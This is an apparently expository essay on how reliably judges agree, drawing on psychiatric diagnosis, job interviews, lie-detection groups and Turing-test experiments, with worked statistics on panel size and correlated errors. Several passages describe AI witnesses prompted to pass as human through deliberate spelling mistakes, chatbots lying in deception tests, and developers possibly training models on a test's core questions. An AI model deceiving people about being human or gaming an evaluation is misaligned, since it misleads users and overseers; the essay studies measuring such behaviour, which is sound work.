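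Depression provides good evidence for this defence. Its diagnostic criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording cannot explain the low kappa. Regier and colleagues suggested that patients with several disorders lowered it. One clinician might diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder in a patient, while a colleague who hears about the same symptoms decides that post-traumatic stress disorder accounts for them all. They would agree on that diagnosis and disagree on the other three. At the Houston site, where many patients had such combinations, kappa was 0.69 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.25 for depression.

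Realistic interviewing can't be the whole reason that agreement was lower for DSM-5 than for DSM-III. Clinicians in the DSM-III trial also used their ordinary interviewing methods, and about two thirds of the patients had two separate interviews, yet Boberg and colleagues give the trial's overall kappa as 0.72.

Regier and colleagues pointed to other differences. Under DSM-III's rules, a more severe diagnosis such as schizophrenia overrode a lesser one such as generalised anxiety disorder, which removed many of the combinations of diagnoses that clinicians later disagreed about. The DSM-III researchers also had fewer than six patients for many diagnoses, so they merged these into broad groups, and two clinicians who chose different anxiety disorders would count as agreeing. These differences probably made agreement easier in the DSM-III trial, but these figures don't show how much of the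 gap they explain.

Separate interviews sometimes produce higher kappas than those for depression. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, combined 46 studies in which researchers repeated a standardised interview with the same people. The pooled kappa was 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72). For mental disorders other than substance use, the pooled kappa ranged from 0.55 for psychoses outside the mood disorders to 0.74 for bipolar disorders.

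A script probably helps clinicians agree, as it also appears to help job interviewers, because it stops them from asking about different things. The comparison with DSM-5 does not prove this, since the patients and clinicians also differed. Results varied across the 46 studies far more than chance would explain, and neither small samples nor the time between interviews accounted for the variation. A clinic that adopts a standardised interview therefore can't assume that its own kappa will be 0.69.

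### Displaced judges and live interrogators

A displaced judge reads a conversation that someone else held, like a clinician working from a recording. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) compared displaced judges with the interrogators who had held the conversations.

A group of 111 undergraduates played 616 live games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with one witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether the witness was human or AI. The AI witnesses were the old chatbot ELIZA and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played under nine sets of instructions. Another 50 students from the same population then read 50 transcripts each, producing 2,500 verdicts, or about four per conversation. To keep timing from biasing the comparison, the researchers ran half the live games, then half the reading, and then the rest of each.

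The live interrogators were right 64% of the time and the displaced judges 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An interrogator who answered "AI" every time would also have been right 64% of the time, because AIs were the witnesses in 395 of the 616 games. The students did not do this. Live interrogators correctly identified 71% of the humans and 60% of the AIs, and displaced judges 73% of the humans and 53% of the AIs.

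Displaced judges gave the same verdict as the original interrogator 68% of the time, and Rathi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43 for that comparison. Among the displaced judges themselves, kappa was 0.54. The 0.43 is higher than 68% agreement implies. Verdicts were split fairly evenly between "human" and "AI", so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa should be about 0.36. The researchers may have calculated the percentage and the kappa from different sets of verdicts. Either value means that people often disagreed about whether the witness in the same conversation was human.

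The displaced judges may have agreed more with one another than with the interrogator because they all had the same information. An interrogator also knew how long each reply had taken and had chosen the questions based on her own suspicions. This did little to improve her accuracy, but it could have led her to a different verdict.

Much of the agreement was on a wrong answer. A prompt called TikTok told GPT-4o to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. Displaced judges took this persona for a human 84% of the time, more often than they recognised real people. Two displaced judges reading the same conversation with it would agree at least 73% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. Inattention can't explain this, because the same judges correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time.

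The judges' reasons suggest why they made the same mistake. They often cited an informal tone as a sign of a human and perfect grammar as a sign of an AI, and the TikTok instructions exploited both cues. One judge was 100% confident that a GPT-4o witness was human because it used abbreviations such as "hbu" and "prob". Another was 100% confident that a real person was an AI, partly because the person talked about bringing chips and guacamole to a party.

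Agreement was much lower in an earlier version of the experiment. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts to 109 psychology students, with about ten students reading each one. These displaced judges gave the same verdict as the original interrogators in 55% of cases. They were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators.

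That is the same percentage as among Boberg's doctors, who had 30 diagnoses to choose from. With two possible answers, that percentage corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.1.

In the 2024 version, the interrogators came from social media and the displaced judges were university students. In the 2025 version, both groups were students at the same university. Rathi, Bergen and Jones suggest that people from similar backgrounds have similar ideas about how humans and AIs write, and might have asked similar questions. If so, some of the improvement from 55% to 68% came from choosing judges who were alike, just as two New York psychiatrists could agree about a patient whom a London psychiatrist would diagnose differently. But the two versions also used different AI models, instructions and conversations, so the change of population may not have been the cause.

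In the 2024 experiment, too, the interrogator partly decided what evidence the next judge would have, like the clinician who stops asking about mania. Displaced judges were less accurate on longer transcripts, even though more text should contain more clues. Interrogators could end a game early, and they may have done so when a witness had given itself away. The short transcripts would then have contained the most revealing answers.

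### Separate interrogations of the same AI

The kappas of 0.43 and 0.54 both come from judges reading the same conversations, so they leave out disagreement caused by different questions. If one interrogator asks about weekend plans and another asks about yesterday's news, the same AI may seem human to the first and not to the second. The readers of each conversation could still agree perfectly with one another, so their agreement would not show this difference.

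Two interrogators can separately question the same AI configuration, meaning one model with fixed instructions and settings, just as two clinicians can separately interview the same patient. This is easier with an AI in one respect, because researchers can start every conversation from the same point, whereas a patient remembers the first interview. But a language model usually generates text partly at random, so even identical questions may get different answers.

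Live Turing tests contain many such pairs, because different interrogators question the same configuration. Their agreement can be calculated from the pass rate. If a share p of interrogators call an AI human, two interrogators picked at random give the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². The five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran give these results:

| AI witness | Pass rate | Chance that two interrogators agree |
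|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 61% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 51% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 65% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 67% |

If the four witnesses count equally, two interrogators agree 61% of the time on average. The average pass rate is 43%, which makes chance agreement 51%:

kappa = (0.61 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.2

This kappa is lower than the DSM-5 kappa for major depression, but that doesn't prove that interrogators are worse judges than psychiatrists. Each interrogator in these games compared the AI with a different human, which added another source of variation, and a different set of four AIs might have produced a higher or lower kappa.

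The students who read transcripts in 2025 provide a closer comparison, since the same people supplied both figures. Their pass rates for the four AI witnesses that appeared most often were 84%, 64%, 30% and 12%. By the same calculation, two displaced judges who read *different* conversations with the same AI would agree 66% of the time, a kappa of about 0.32. Rathi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.54 for two judges who read the same conversation. That figure also covers human witnesses and less common sets of instructions, so the gap is only approximate, but higher agreement on the same conversation is what Chmielewski's recordings and separate interviews would lead us to expect.

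Researchers could find out where the disagreement comes from by combining the two designs and giving each of these separate conversations to several displaced judges. If judges who read the same conversation agree, but verdicts differ between conversations, the disagreement comes from the questions or the AI's replies. If judges who read the same conversation disagree, it comes from the judges themselves, and better questions may not help much.

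## Do structured questions and panels improve interviews?

Employers who interview job applicants face the same sources of disagreement as psychiatrists and Turing testers. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much it helps to script the interview and to add interviewers.

In a structured interview, the employer fixes the rules in advance. In the strictest version, every applicant answers the same questions, and interviewers score the answers on an anchored scale, which describes what earns each score. A shop might ask how an applicant would deal with an angry customer, and award 1 point for arguing back, 3 for apologising and 5 for finding out what went wrong and fixing it. Each interviewer records her scores before discussing the applicant with anyone. The employer then combines the scores using a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking the average.

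Most interviews that researchers call structured follow only some of these rules. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) checked 104 interviews from the research literature against a list of 15 features and found about six per interview. Applicants answered the same questions in 74% of the interviews, and 66% had anchored scales. Only 11% combined scores by a statistical rule, and only 4% stopped interviewers from discussing applicants between interviews. Some articles may not have reported every feature the interviews had, but the evidence for structured interviews mainly supports shared questions and scales.

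### Agreement between interviewers

Studies of job interviews usually measure agreement as the correlation between two interviewers' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. These correlations are not directly comparable with the kappas for psychiatrists. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 of them, covering 32,428 people. The average was 0.74 for panel interviews, in which several interviewers see the applicant together, and 0.44 when different interviewers saw the applicant separately.

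This doesn't mean that panels judge applicants better. Huffcutt and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: momentary lapses, changes in the applicant from one occasion to the next, and differences in how interviewers evaluate what they hear. Agreement within a panel doesn't measure the second, just as a shared recording can't show what a patient would have told another psychiatrist. If an applicant slept badly and gives poor answers, everyone on the panel hears them and may agree that she is a poor candidate.

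For a long time, researchers had little evidence of how large this effect was. In *Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) found only one study in which each applicant had two separate interviews, and it had 37 applicants. All their other figures came from raters who shared an interview, and averaged 0.81. After the journal had accepted their article, another researcher sent them 41 results from separate interviews, which averaged only 0.52. They attributed the gap to changes in applicants between interviews, but this probably overstates how much applicants changed, because separate interviewers may also have asked different questions.

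Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) combined 111 measurements of agreement between interviewers and found that standardising the questions helped more in separate interviews than in panels, whose members hear the same questions anyway. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) reports that average agreement for individual interviews was 0.59 when they were highly structured and 0.37 when they were unstructured. Interrogators in a Turing test hold separate conversations, so a common set of questions should help them more than it would help a panel.

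Even then, a lot of disagreement would remain. Huffcutt and colleagues found that interviewers who conducted highly structured interviews separately agreed less than expected. An applicant can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, and a language model can do the same within a minute.

### Does more agreement mean better hiring?

Judge and colleagues report that the correlation between interview scores and later job performance was 0.31 for structured interviews and 0.23 for unstructured ones. This gain of 0.08 is much smaller than the gain of 0.22 in agreement.

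More consistent scoring could explain most of that improvement, even if structured interviews measured nothing new. Random error weakens a score's correlation with anything else, in proportion to the square root of the score's reliability. If unstructured interviews became as reliable as highly structured ones and did not change in any other way, their correlation with performance would rise to about 0.29:

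0.23 × √(0.59 / 0.37) ≈ 0.29

This is a rough calculation, because the figures for reliability and prediction come from different sets of interviews. Unstructured interviews score much lower in more recent estimates than in earlier ones, and structured interviews rank first among the selection methods compared. So the real gap between the two may be too wide for consistency alone to explain.

Employers also never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, which makes both correlations look weaker than they are. A meta-analysis by Huffcutt and Arthur corrected for this and estimated a correlation of 0.57 for highly structured interviews. Judge and colleagues are wary of that figure because the correction changes the result greatly and experts disagree about how to make it.

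Another possible remedy is to find the best interviewers. Judge and colleagues describe work by Pulakos and others on 62 interviewers who each conducted about 25 structured interviews. The correlation between an interviewer's scores and the performance they were meant to predict ranged from −0.10 to 0.65. Judge and colleagues conclude that interviewers differ vastly, but 25 interviews each are too few to distinguish skill from luck. If all 62 interviewers had been equally good, with a true correlation of 0.3, chance would still have spread their results from about −0.1 to 0.7.

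### Combining scores by rule or by impression

Conway and colleagues found that having several ratings of an applicant was useful when researchers combined them mechanically, such as by averaging scores of 2, 3 and 4. They found no evidence that it was useful when people combined them by impression, such as by talking it over and settling on whatever score felt right. That is weaker than evidence that it is useless, but Huffcutt reached a similar conclusion in his 1992 dissertation.

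Averaging works because interviewers' independent errors partly cancel out. If scores from two separate interviews correlate at 0.44, their average has a reliability of about 0.61. People who combine scores by impression may give more weight to a vivid answer or a forceful colleague for one applicant but not the next.

Impressions also depend on memory. Judge and colleagues describe an experiment in which managers watched a 20-minute video of an interview and then answered 20 factual questions about it. The average manager got only ten right. This is a good reason to score each answer as soon as the applicant gives it. Judges in a typed conversation can scroll back to check what was said.

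### What discussion adds

A strict rule against discussion has a drawback, because judges can't tell one another what they noticed. *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (Medical Xpress, 2015) describes experiments in which Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley tested whether talking helps people recognise lies. Participants watched videos of people making statements and judged each statement true or false, either alone or in groups of three. Individuals were right 53.6% of the time in each of the first two experiments, while groups were right 61.7% and 60.3% of the time.

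The third experiment used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose contestants may lie for prizes of up to £100,000, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. Groups again did better than individuals (53.2% correct against 48.7%), but their accuracy was still too close to chance to be much use for catching a particular liar.

Klein and Epley also checked whether pooling opinions without discussion would have worked as well. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that when they averaged the verdicts of three people, accuracy in the first experiment was only 54%. We should expect about this result, because voting adds little when each judge is barely better than chance. If three independent judges are each right 53.6% of the time, their majority is right about 55% of the time.

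Almost all the benefit of discussion was in recognising lies. Groups identified 63.9% of lies and individuals 51.2%, but groups were little better at recognising true statements. Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004), in *Individual and small group accuracy*, found the same pattern when groups of six students deliberated about videos of other students giving their opinions. A test that included only lying chatbots would therefore exaggerate the benefit of discussion. The students who deliberated also felt more confident in their abilities afterwards, though they were no better at recognising the truth.

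Reading other people's reasons may partly substitute for talking to them. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues asked 250 people to judge 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. Then 200 of them saw the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants and could change their minds. The other 50 saw only a summary of each story. Across all participants, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%, and the number of other opinions had no significant effect.

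The verdicts that participants saw were right about 70% of the time, so participants would have done better to copy one at random. Part of the small gain may have come from a second look, since people who saw one other opinion did not improve significantly more than people who saw a summary. In *Thinking together*, however, participants became better at recognising fake news after a brief group discussion than after extra time to think alone.

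Hamlin and colleagues also cite two experiments in which groups had no significant advantage in detecting lies. One tested pairs, and the other had only two speakers to judge, so its result may have depended on those two people.

### When discussion makes a group worse

When people talk before they vote, one person's mistake can spread to the whole group. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) measured this with 250 students who judged whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. The students voted in groups of five, by majority rule. Only some groups could exchange messages, for up to three minutes before each vote. Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of participants had leaned towards the right answer beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40% had.

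| Statements | One member, no chat | Majority, no chat | One member, after chat | Majority, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% right | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

On easy statements, members who chatted were slightly more accurate than those who did not, but their groups were less accurate than the groups that did not chat. Five independent voters who are each right 81% of the time should produce a correct majority 95% of the time. The groups that chatted were right only 83% of the time, hardly better than one member, because people who had talked to each other tended to be wrong about the same statements. The groups that did not chat were right 92% of the time, as expected from independent votes.

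On hard statements, judging independently was a disadvantage because most members started with the same wrong belief, and voting amplified it. Discussion doubled the groups' accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right.

Judges of AI may face hard or easy cases. GPT-4o's TikTok persona was a hard case, fooling Rathi's displaced judges 84% of the time. If five such judges voted independently, the majority would be right only about 3% of the time. Discussion might help if one of them knew that a prompt can make a chatbot write like a teenager. ELIZA was an easy case, so discussion could help only a little and might do harm. Testers often won't know beforehand whether an AI will be hard or easy to judge.

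Burdea and Woon also warn that the least informed and most overconfident members may dominate a group. In a group, the student who was completely certain that a real person was an AI might have persuaded the others.

Researchers can get some of the benefits of discussion and still keep independent verdicts by having each judge record a private verdict before discussing the case and another afterwards. The first verdicts show how far the judges agree independently, and comparing both sets with the right answer shows whether discussion helped. ScienceAlert reports that in a later, unpublished study, Klein found that discussion helped even when groups did not have to agree, so judges may not need to reach a consensus. But the second verdicts are not independent, so researchers shouldn't count five people who discussed a case as five separate pieces of evidence.

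### The Turing Hotel

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) turned the Turing test into a group conversation. People and AIs chatted in rooms of four for three minutes, then every participant, including the AIs, judged which of the others were human. The experiment had 17 people and 19 AIs, which ran on four fairly small language models.

People were right 72% of the time and the AIs 47%. Di Maio and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. A random guess would do that one time in eight, so 72% is far above chance.

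The other results suggest a less flattering interpretation of the 72% figure. People found 66% of the humans, but only half of the participants they labelled human were human, so they mislabelled one AI for every human they found. If 72% is the share of individual labels that were right, their mistakes (the humans they missed plus the AIs they mislabelled) equal the number of humans. Labelling every participant an AI would have produced the same number of mistakes and also scored 72%.

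The format also gave the AIs a lot of control over the evidence. They sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people did, and their messages were more than three times as long. A talkative AI could crowd out exchanges that would have helped a judge recognise another participant. Judges in the same room saw the same conversation, so their verdicts were not independent, even though each gave a separate answer.

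Seventeen people are enough to show that the format works in practice and to suggest ideas for a larger experiment, but too few to estimate how well people in general would do. If each had given one verdict and twelve had been right, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from 47% to 87%. Extra rounds would measure these 17 people more precisely but would not make them more representative. Thirteen of them worked or studied in computing, two in the humanities or social sciences, one in medicine and one in the physical or formal sciences, so Di Maio and colleagues rightly call their comparison of these backgrounds exploratory.

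### What interrogators choose to ask

Interrogators mostly chat when they choose their own questions. Jones and Bergen classified what interrogators did in five-minute games, and a game could fall into several categories. Interrogators made small talk, for example about the witness's job or day, in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

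Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or when they tried to override the AI's instructions, but both strategies were relatively rare. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies.

These results don't prove that strange remarks expose machines, because interrogators chose their own strategies and those who thought of an unusual one may have been better judges anyway. Jones and Bergen also had GPT-4o do the classifying, although their earlier work suggested that it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Researchers could find out which questions work by assigning them to interrogators at random.

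Turing testers can find out which questions work much more easily than employers can. An employer may wait a year to learn whether an interview question predicted anything, and even then only for the people she hired. Testers know at once which witness was human. They could try fifty questions in a pilot experiment, keep the ones that best separate people from AIs, and give them to every interrogator so that no one spends the whole game on small talk.

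Anchored scales need the same check, because a scale that rewarded spelling mistakes would make judges agree on the wrong answer. In a deception test, researchers can tie the scale to facts they know. The chatbot selling the car with the failing gearbox might score 0 if it admits the fault, 1 if it avoids the question and 2 if it says the gearbox is sound.

### A fixed core and a free part

The main objection to a script is that it removes what makes the Turing test difficult. Turing's interrogator could ask about anything and follow up a suspicious answer. Jones and Bergen value the test for this reason, and contrast it with fixed benchmarks, on which an AI can score well by memorising answers. A Turing test with ten published questions would be another fixed benchmark. Keeping the questions secret helps only for a while, because testers have to ask the AI those questions and its developer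 may be able to read the conversations.

Too rigid a script may also make interviews less informative. Huffcutt (1992), in *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, found that more standardised interviews predicted job performance better up to a point, and worse beyond it. This makes sense, because an interviewer who can't follow up a vague answer may never learn why it was vague. But we can't infer from one dissertation where that point lies in a Turing test.

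A test can combine structured and free questioning. In a fifteen-minute game, an interrogator might spend the first five minutes asking both witnesses three core questions in identical words, without follow-ups. She then records which witness she thinks is human and how confident she is. For the remaining ten minutes she asks whatever she likes, and then gives a second verdict. Five minutes would be too short for both stages, since the median five-minute game in Jones and Bergen's experiment had only eight messages.

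Testers can make the core questions harder to learn by drawing them at random from a large bank, one from each of three categories. This makes games somewhat less comparable, because two interrogators may get questions of different difficulty. Testers could check how much this matters by including a few of the same questions in every game.

Researchers should report the two verdicts separately. If interrogators are right 60% of the time after the core questions and 70% after the free part, the improvement may come from free questioning or just from having more time. A comparison group should therefore spend the last ten minutes on further scripted questions. Interrogators may also stick to their first verdict because they have already committed to it. Displaced judges who read only the free part would not have that problem.

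Testers can also use separate scores to detect whether an AI has learned the core questions. Suppose earlier models fooled 40% of judges in both parts, and a new model fools 70% of interrogators after the core questions but only 45% of the judges who read just the free part. Its developer may have trained it on the core questions, or those questions may no longer distinguish current models from people. Testers can replace the core questions and repeat that part of the test. If the new model's pass rate falls towards 45%, it had probably learned the old questions.

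## How many judges does a verdict on humanlikeness or deception need?

The number of judges needed depends on what the tester wants to claim. Twelve people may be enough to give one chatbot conversation a stable score, but they are far too few to estimate how often the chatbot passes as human. For some conversations, adding judges makes the panel more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

### A stable score for one transcript

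Suppose a researcher gives a transcript to several displaced judges and scores it by the share who call the witness human. She wants a score that would stay much the same if she recruited other judges from the same pool. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average across k independent judges from r, the reliability of one judge:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

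Each judge's score reflects what all the judges see in the transcript, plus that judge's own error. Averaging the scores of k judges keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the individual errors by k. The formula gives the expected correlation between the average scores of two panels of k judges rating the same transcripts.

In the 2025 transcript experiment described earlier, kappa was 0.43 between displaced judges and the original interrogators, and 0.54 among the displaced judges themselves. Using these values as r gives:

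| Number of judges | Reliability if r = 0.43 | Reliability if r = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

At the lower value, six judges reach 0.8 and twelve reach 0.9. At the higher value, four and eight are enough.

Using kappa as r is an approximation. The formula takes the correlation between two judges' verdicts, which equals kappa if both judges say "human" equally often and is higher than kappa if one is more suspicious than the other. If the correlation is nearer the 0.36 implied by the judges' 68% agreement, the researcher needs eight judges to reach 0.8 and sixteen to reach 0.9.

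Scoring a chatbot takes more people than scoring one of its transcripts, because each person has to question the chatbot separately. In the games that Jones and Bergen ran, kappa between separate interrogations worked out to about 0.2. At that value, a tester needs 16 interrogators for a reliability of 0.8 and 36 for 0.9.

Trained raters may be no more reliable individually. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) analysed an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored the same 140 recordings of spoken English, nearly all by learners. The average of all the raters' fluency scores had a reliability of 0.979. By the formula, this implies a reliability of only 0.371 for a single rater, so an examiner would need seven raters to reach 0.8 and sixteen to reach 0.9. The scores of any two raters correlated at 0.39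 on average, so the formula fits these data fairly well.

Individual raters' scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62 on average, with a median of 0.73 and a maximum of 0.88. The average is probably below the median because a minority of raters agreed poorly with everyone else. Screening out such raters could improve a small panel as much as enlarging it.

The formula also assumes that judges are answering the same question. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) asked ten native speakers of Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, to rate AI-written sentences for readability from 1 to 7. Seven gave GPT-4o's sentences an average of 1.4 or lower, and two gave them an average of 6.6 or higher. The lead reviewer explained that the sentences were in good Hausa, a different language, so the high ratings were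 mistakes.

DeRenzi and colleagues estimated that the 95% interval for GPT-4o's average would span 5.86 points with two raters and 3.91 with four, on a scale six points long. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the interval would span 2.60 points with two raters. Adding more raters would eventually have brought the estimate of GPT-4o's average close to 2.6, a score that matches neither group's opinion. Asking the reviewer why the raters disagreed was more useful.

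### A correct verdict

A tester may instead want a panel to decide correctly whether a witness is human or whether a chatbot lied. Taking a majority vote helps if each judge is right more often than not, and hurts if each is wrong more often than not. These are the chances that a majority of independent judges will be right:

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
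| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 16% | 3% | 0.1% |

The bottom row describes the GPT-4o persona that displaced judges called human in 84% of their verdicts. Two panels of fifteen such judges would nearly always reach the same wrong verdict, that the persona is human.

Displaced judges in the 2024 experiment by Rathi and colleagues correctly identified ELIZA as an AI 85% of the time, but the best GPT-4 witness only 22% of the time. If nine such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about ELIZA 99% of the time but would call the GPT-4 witness human about 97% of the time. The judges called real people human in 58% of verdicts, so a majority of nine would call them human about 69% of the time.

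Testers who know only judges' average accuracy can misjudge how often a majority vote will be right. If each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test's conversations and 30% of the time on the hard half, a single judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of five judges is right 58% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen only 52%, because adding judges barely raises accuracy on the easy conversations and sharply lowers it on the hard ones. A tester who looked up 60% in the table would have expected a majority vote of fifteen to be right 79% of the time.

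Individuals in Klein and Epley's lie-detection experiments were right 53.6% of the time. At that accuracy, a tester would need about 520 independent judges per statement for the majority to be right 95% of the time. She would need about 65 at 60% accuracy and about 15 at 70%. Finding better judges, or giving judges better evidence, is likely to be cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people to judge whether a chatbot lied in one statement.

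### When judges share their mistakes

All these majority-vote figures assume that judges make their mistakes independently. In practice, the same cue, such as a spelling mistake, may mislead them all. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that a panel with shared errors is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

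Twelve judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 2.8, independent judges. Five such judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and a hundred to 3.26. However many judges the tester adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is about 3.3.

Correlation between judges is good in the Spearman–Brown formula and bad in this one because the two formulas serve different aims. If a researcher wants to know how a transcript strikes people like her judges, their agreement is useful even if they are all mistaken about the witness. If she wants to know the truth about the witness, she gains little from a judge who repeats the others' mistakes.

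Extra judges add less information when they tend to make the same mistakes, and this effect can be severe among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

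The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

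A second, larger panel was worth little more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which is about labelling products for online shops, 21 AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing model another prompt.

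People seem to share fewer mistakes than these models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of sentences, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the same annotators' majority answer was used as the answer key, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Kohli also treated annotators as interchangeable.

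In a Turing test, the answer key doesn't depend on the judges, and the correlation looks much higher. The 2025 displaced judges were right about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges of the same transcript would both be right or both be wrong 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Their kappa of 0.54 implies that they agreed about 77% of the time, and with only two possible verdicts, agreeing means being right together or wrong together. The correlation between their errors was therefore about 0.5:

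(0.77 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.5

By this estimate, those judges would provide about as much information as two independent judges, however many were used. Much of the correlation arises because some AI witnesses fooled nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, so a different set of witnesses would give a different correlation.

A Finnish-language test shows how such a correlation can arise. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question a human and ChatGPT 5.2 side by side and explain each judgment. Sixteen cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written an answer, in a total of 23 judgments. Of these, 15 were wrong, 6 were undecided and 2 were right, because the AI had usually written the colloquial answer. Recruiting more people with the same belief would have produced more of the same errors.

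### The pass rate of a system

A pass rate is a claim about a system, so the tester needs many conversations as well as many verdicts. If she collects n independent verdicts, each on a separate conversation, and a share p of them are "human", the 95% interval extends on each side by about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The interval is widest when p is 50%. To estimate a pass rate of 50% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 385 verdicts. For 10 points she needs 97, and for 3 points about 1,070. Halving the margin takes four times as many verdicts. To estimate the difference between two systems to within 5 points, she needs about 770 verdicts on each, because both pass rates are uncertain.

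A deception test needs to measure both how often judges detect lies and how often they wrongly call honest statements lies. A judge who accuses every chatbot of lying will catch every lie, even if they can't tell lies from honest statements. Estimating both rates to within 5 percentage points could take 385 verdicts on lying chatbots and another 385 on honest ones.

Testers often ask each judge for several verdicts, which makes recruitment cheaper. But a suspicious judge will say "machine" more often than other judges in every game, so four of her verdicts give the tester less information than one verdict from each of four people. If each judge gives m verdicts, and verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the number of verdicts required rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so the tester needs about 500 verdicts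 from 125 judges instead of one verdict from each of 385 judges.

Using fewer judges and more games is usually worthwhile, but less so as each judge gives more verdicts. With twenty verdicts per judge, the tester would need only 56 judges, but they would have to play about 1,120 games. With only ten judges, she could never get the margin much below 10 points, because at a correlation of 0.1, even unlimited verdicts from ten people are only as precise as 100 independent ones.

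The adjustment applies only when the same judge gives more than one verdict on the system whose pass rate the tester wants. GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate needs no adjustment because each interrogator judged the persona-prompted GPT-4.5 only once.

### When finding no difference counts as a pass

Many testers say that an AI passes if its pass rate is "not significantly different from 50%". This rule makes small experiments easier to pass. A result is significant only if it would be surprising when the true rate is 50%, and with few verdicts hardly any result is surprising. Failing to find a difference is good evidence that there is none only if the experiment would probably have detected a real difference.

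Segersven and Henttonen registered this rule before collecting data and predicted that the AI would fail. In the 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the AI and 3 were too unsure to count either way, so the researchers concluded that the AI had passed. If we count an undecided verdict as half right, the judges were right 51% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 68%. Even if judges could identify the human 65% of the time, about half of all experiments this size would not find a significant result.

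The same rule can pass a model with one group of judges and fail it with another. In the experiment by Jones and Bergen, online interrogators judged GPT-4.5 without a persona to be the human in 32 of 76 games (42%), which was not significantly below chance. Undergraduates did so in 18 of 65 games (28%), which was significantly below chance. Yet the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the online group runs from 32% to 53%, so even those interrogators may have found the model quite easy to detect.

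Jones and Bergen recognised the problem and used ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a weak machine. That check rules out the possibility that nobody was trying, but an experiment large enough to show that people can detect ELIZA can still be too small to show that they detect a better chatbot 58% of the time.

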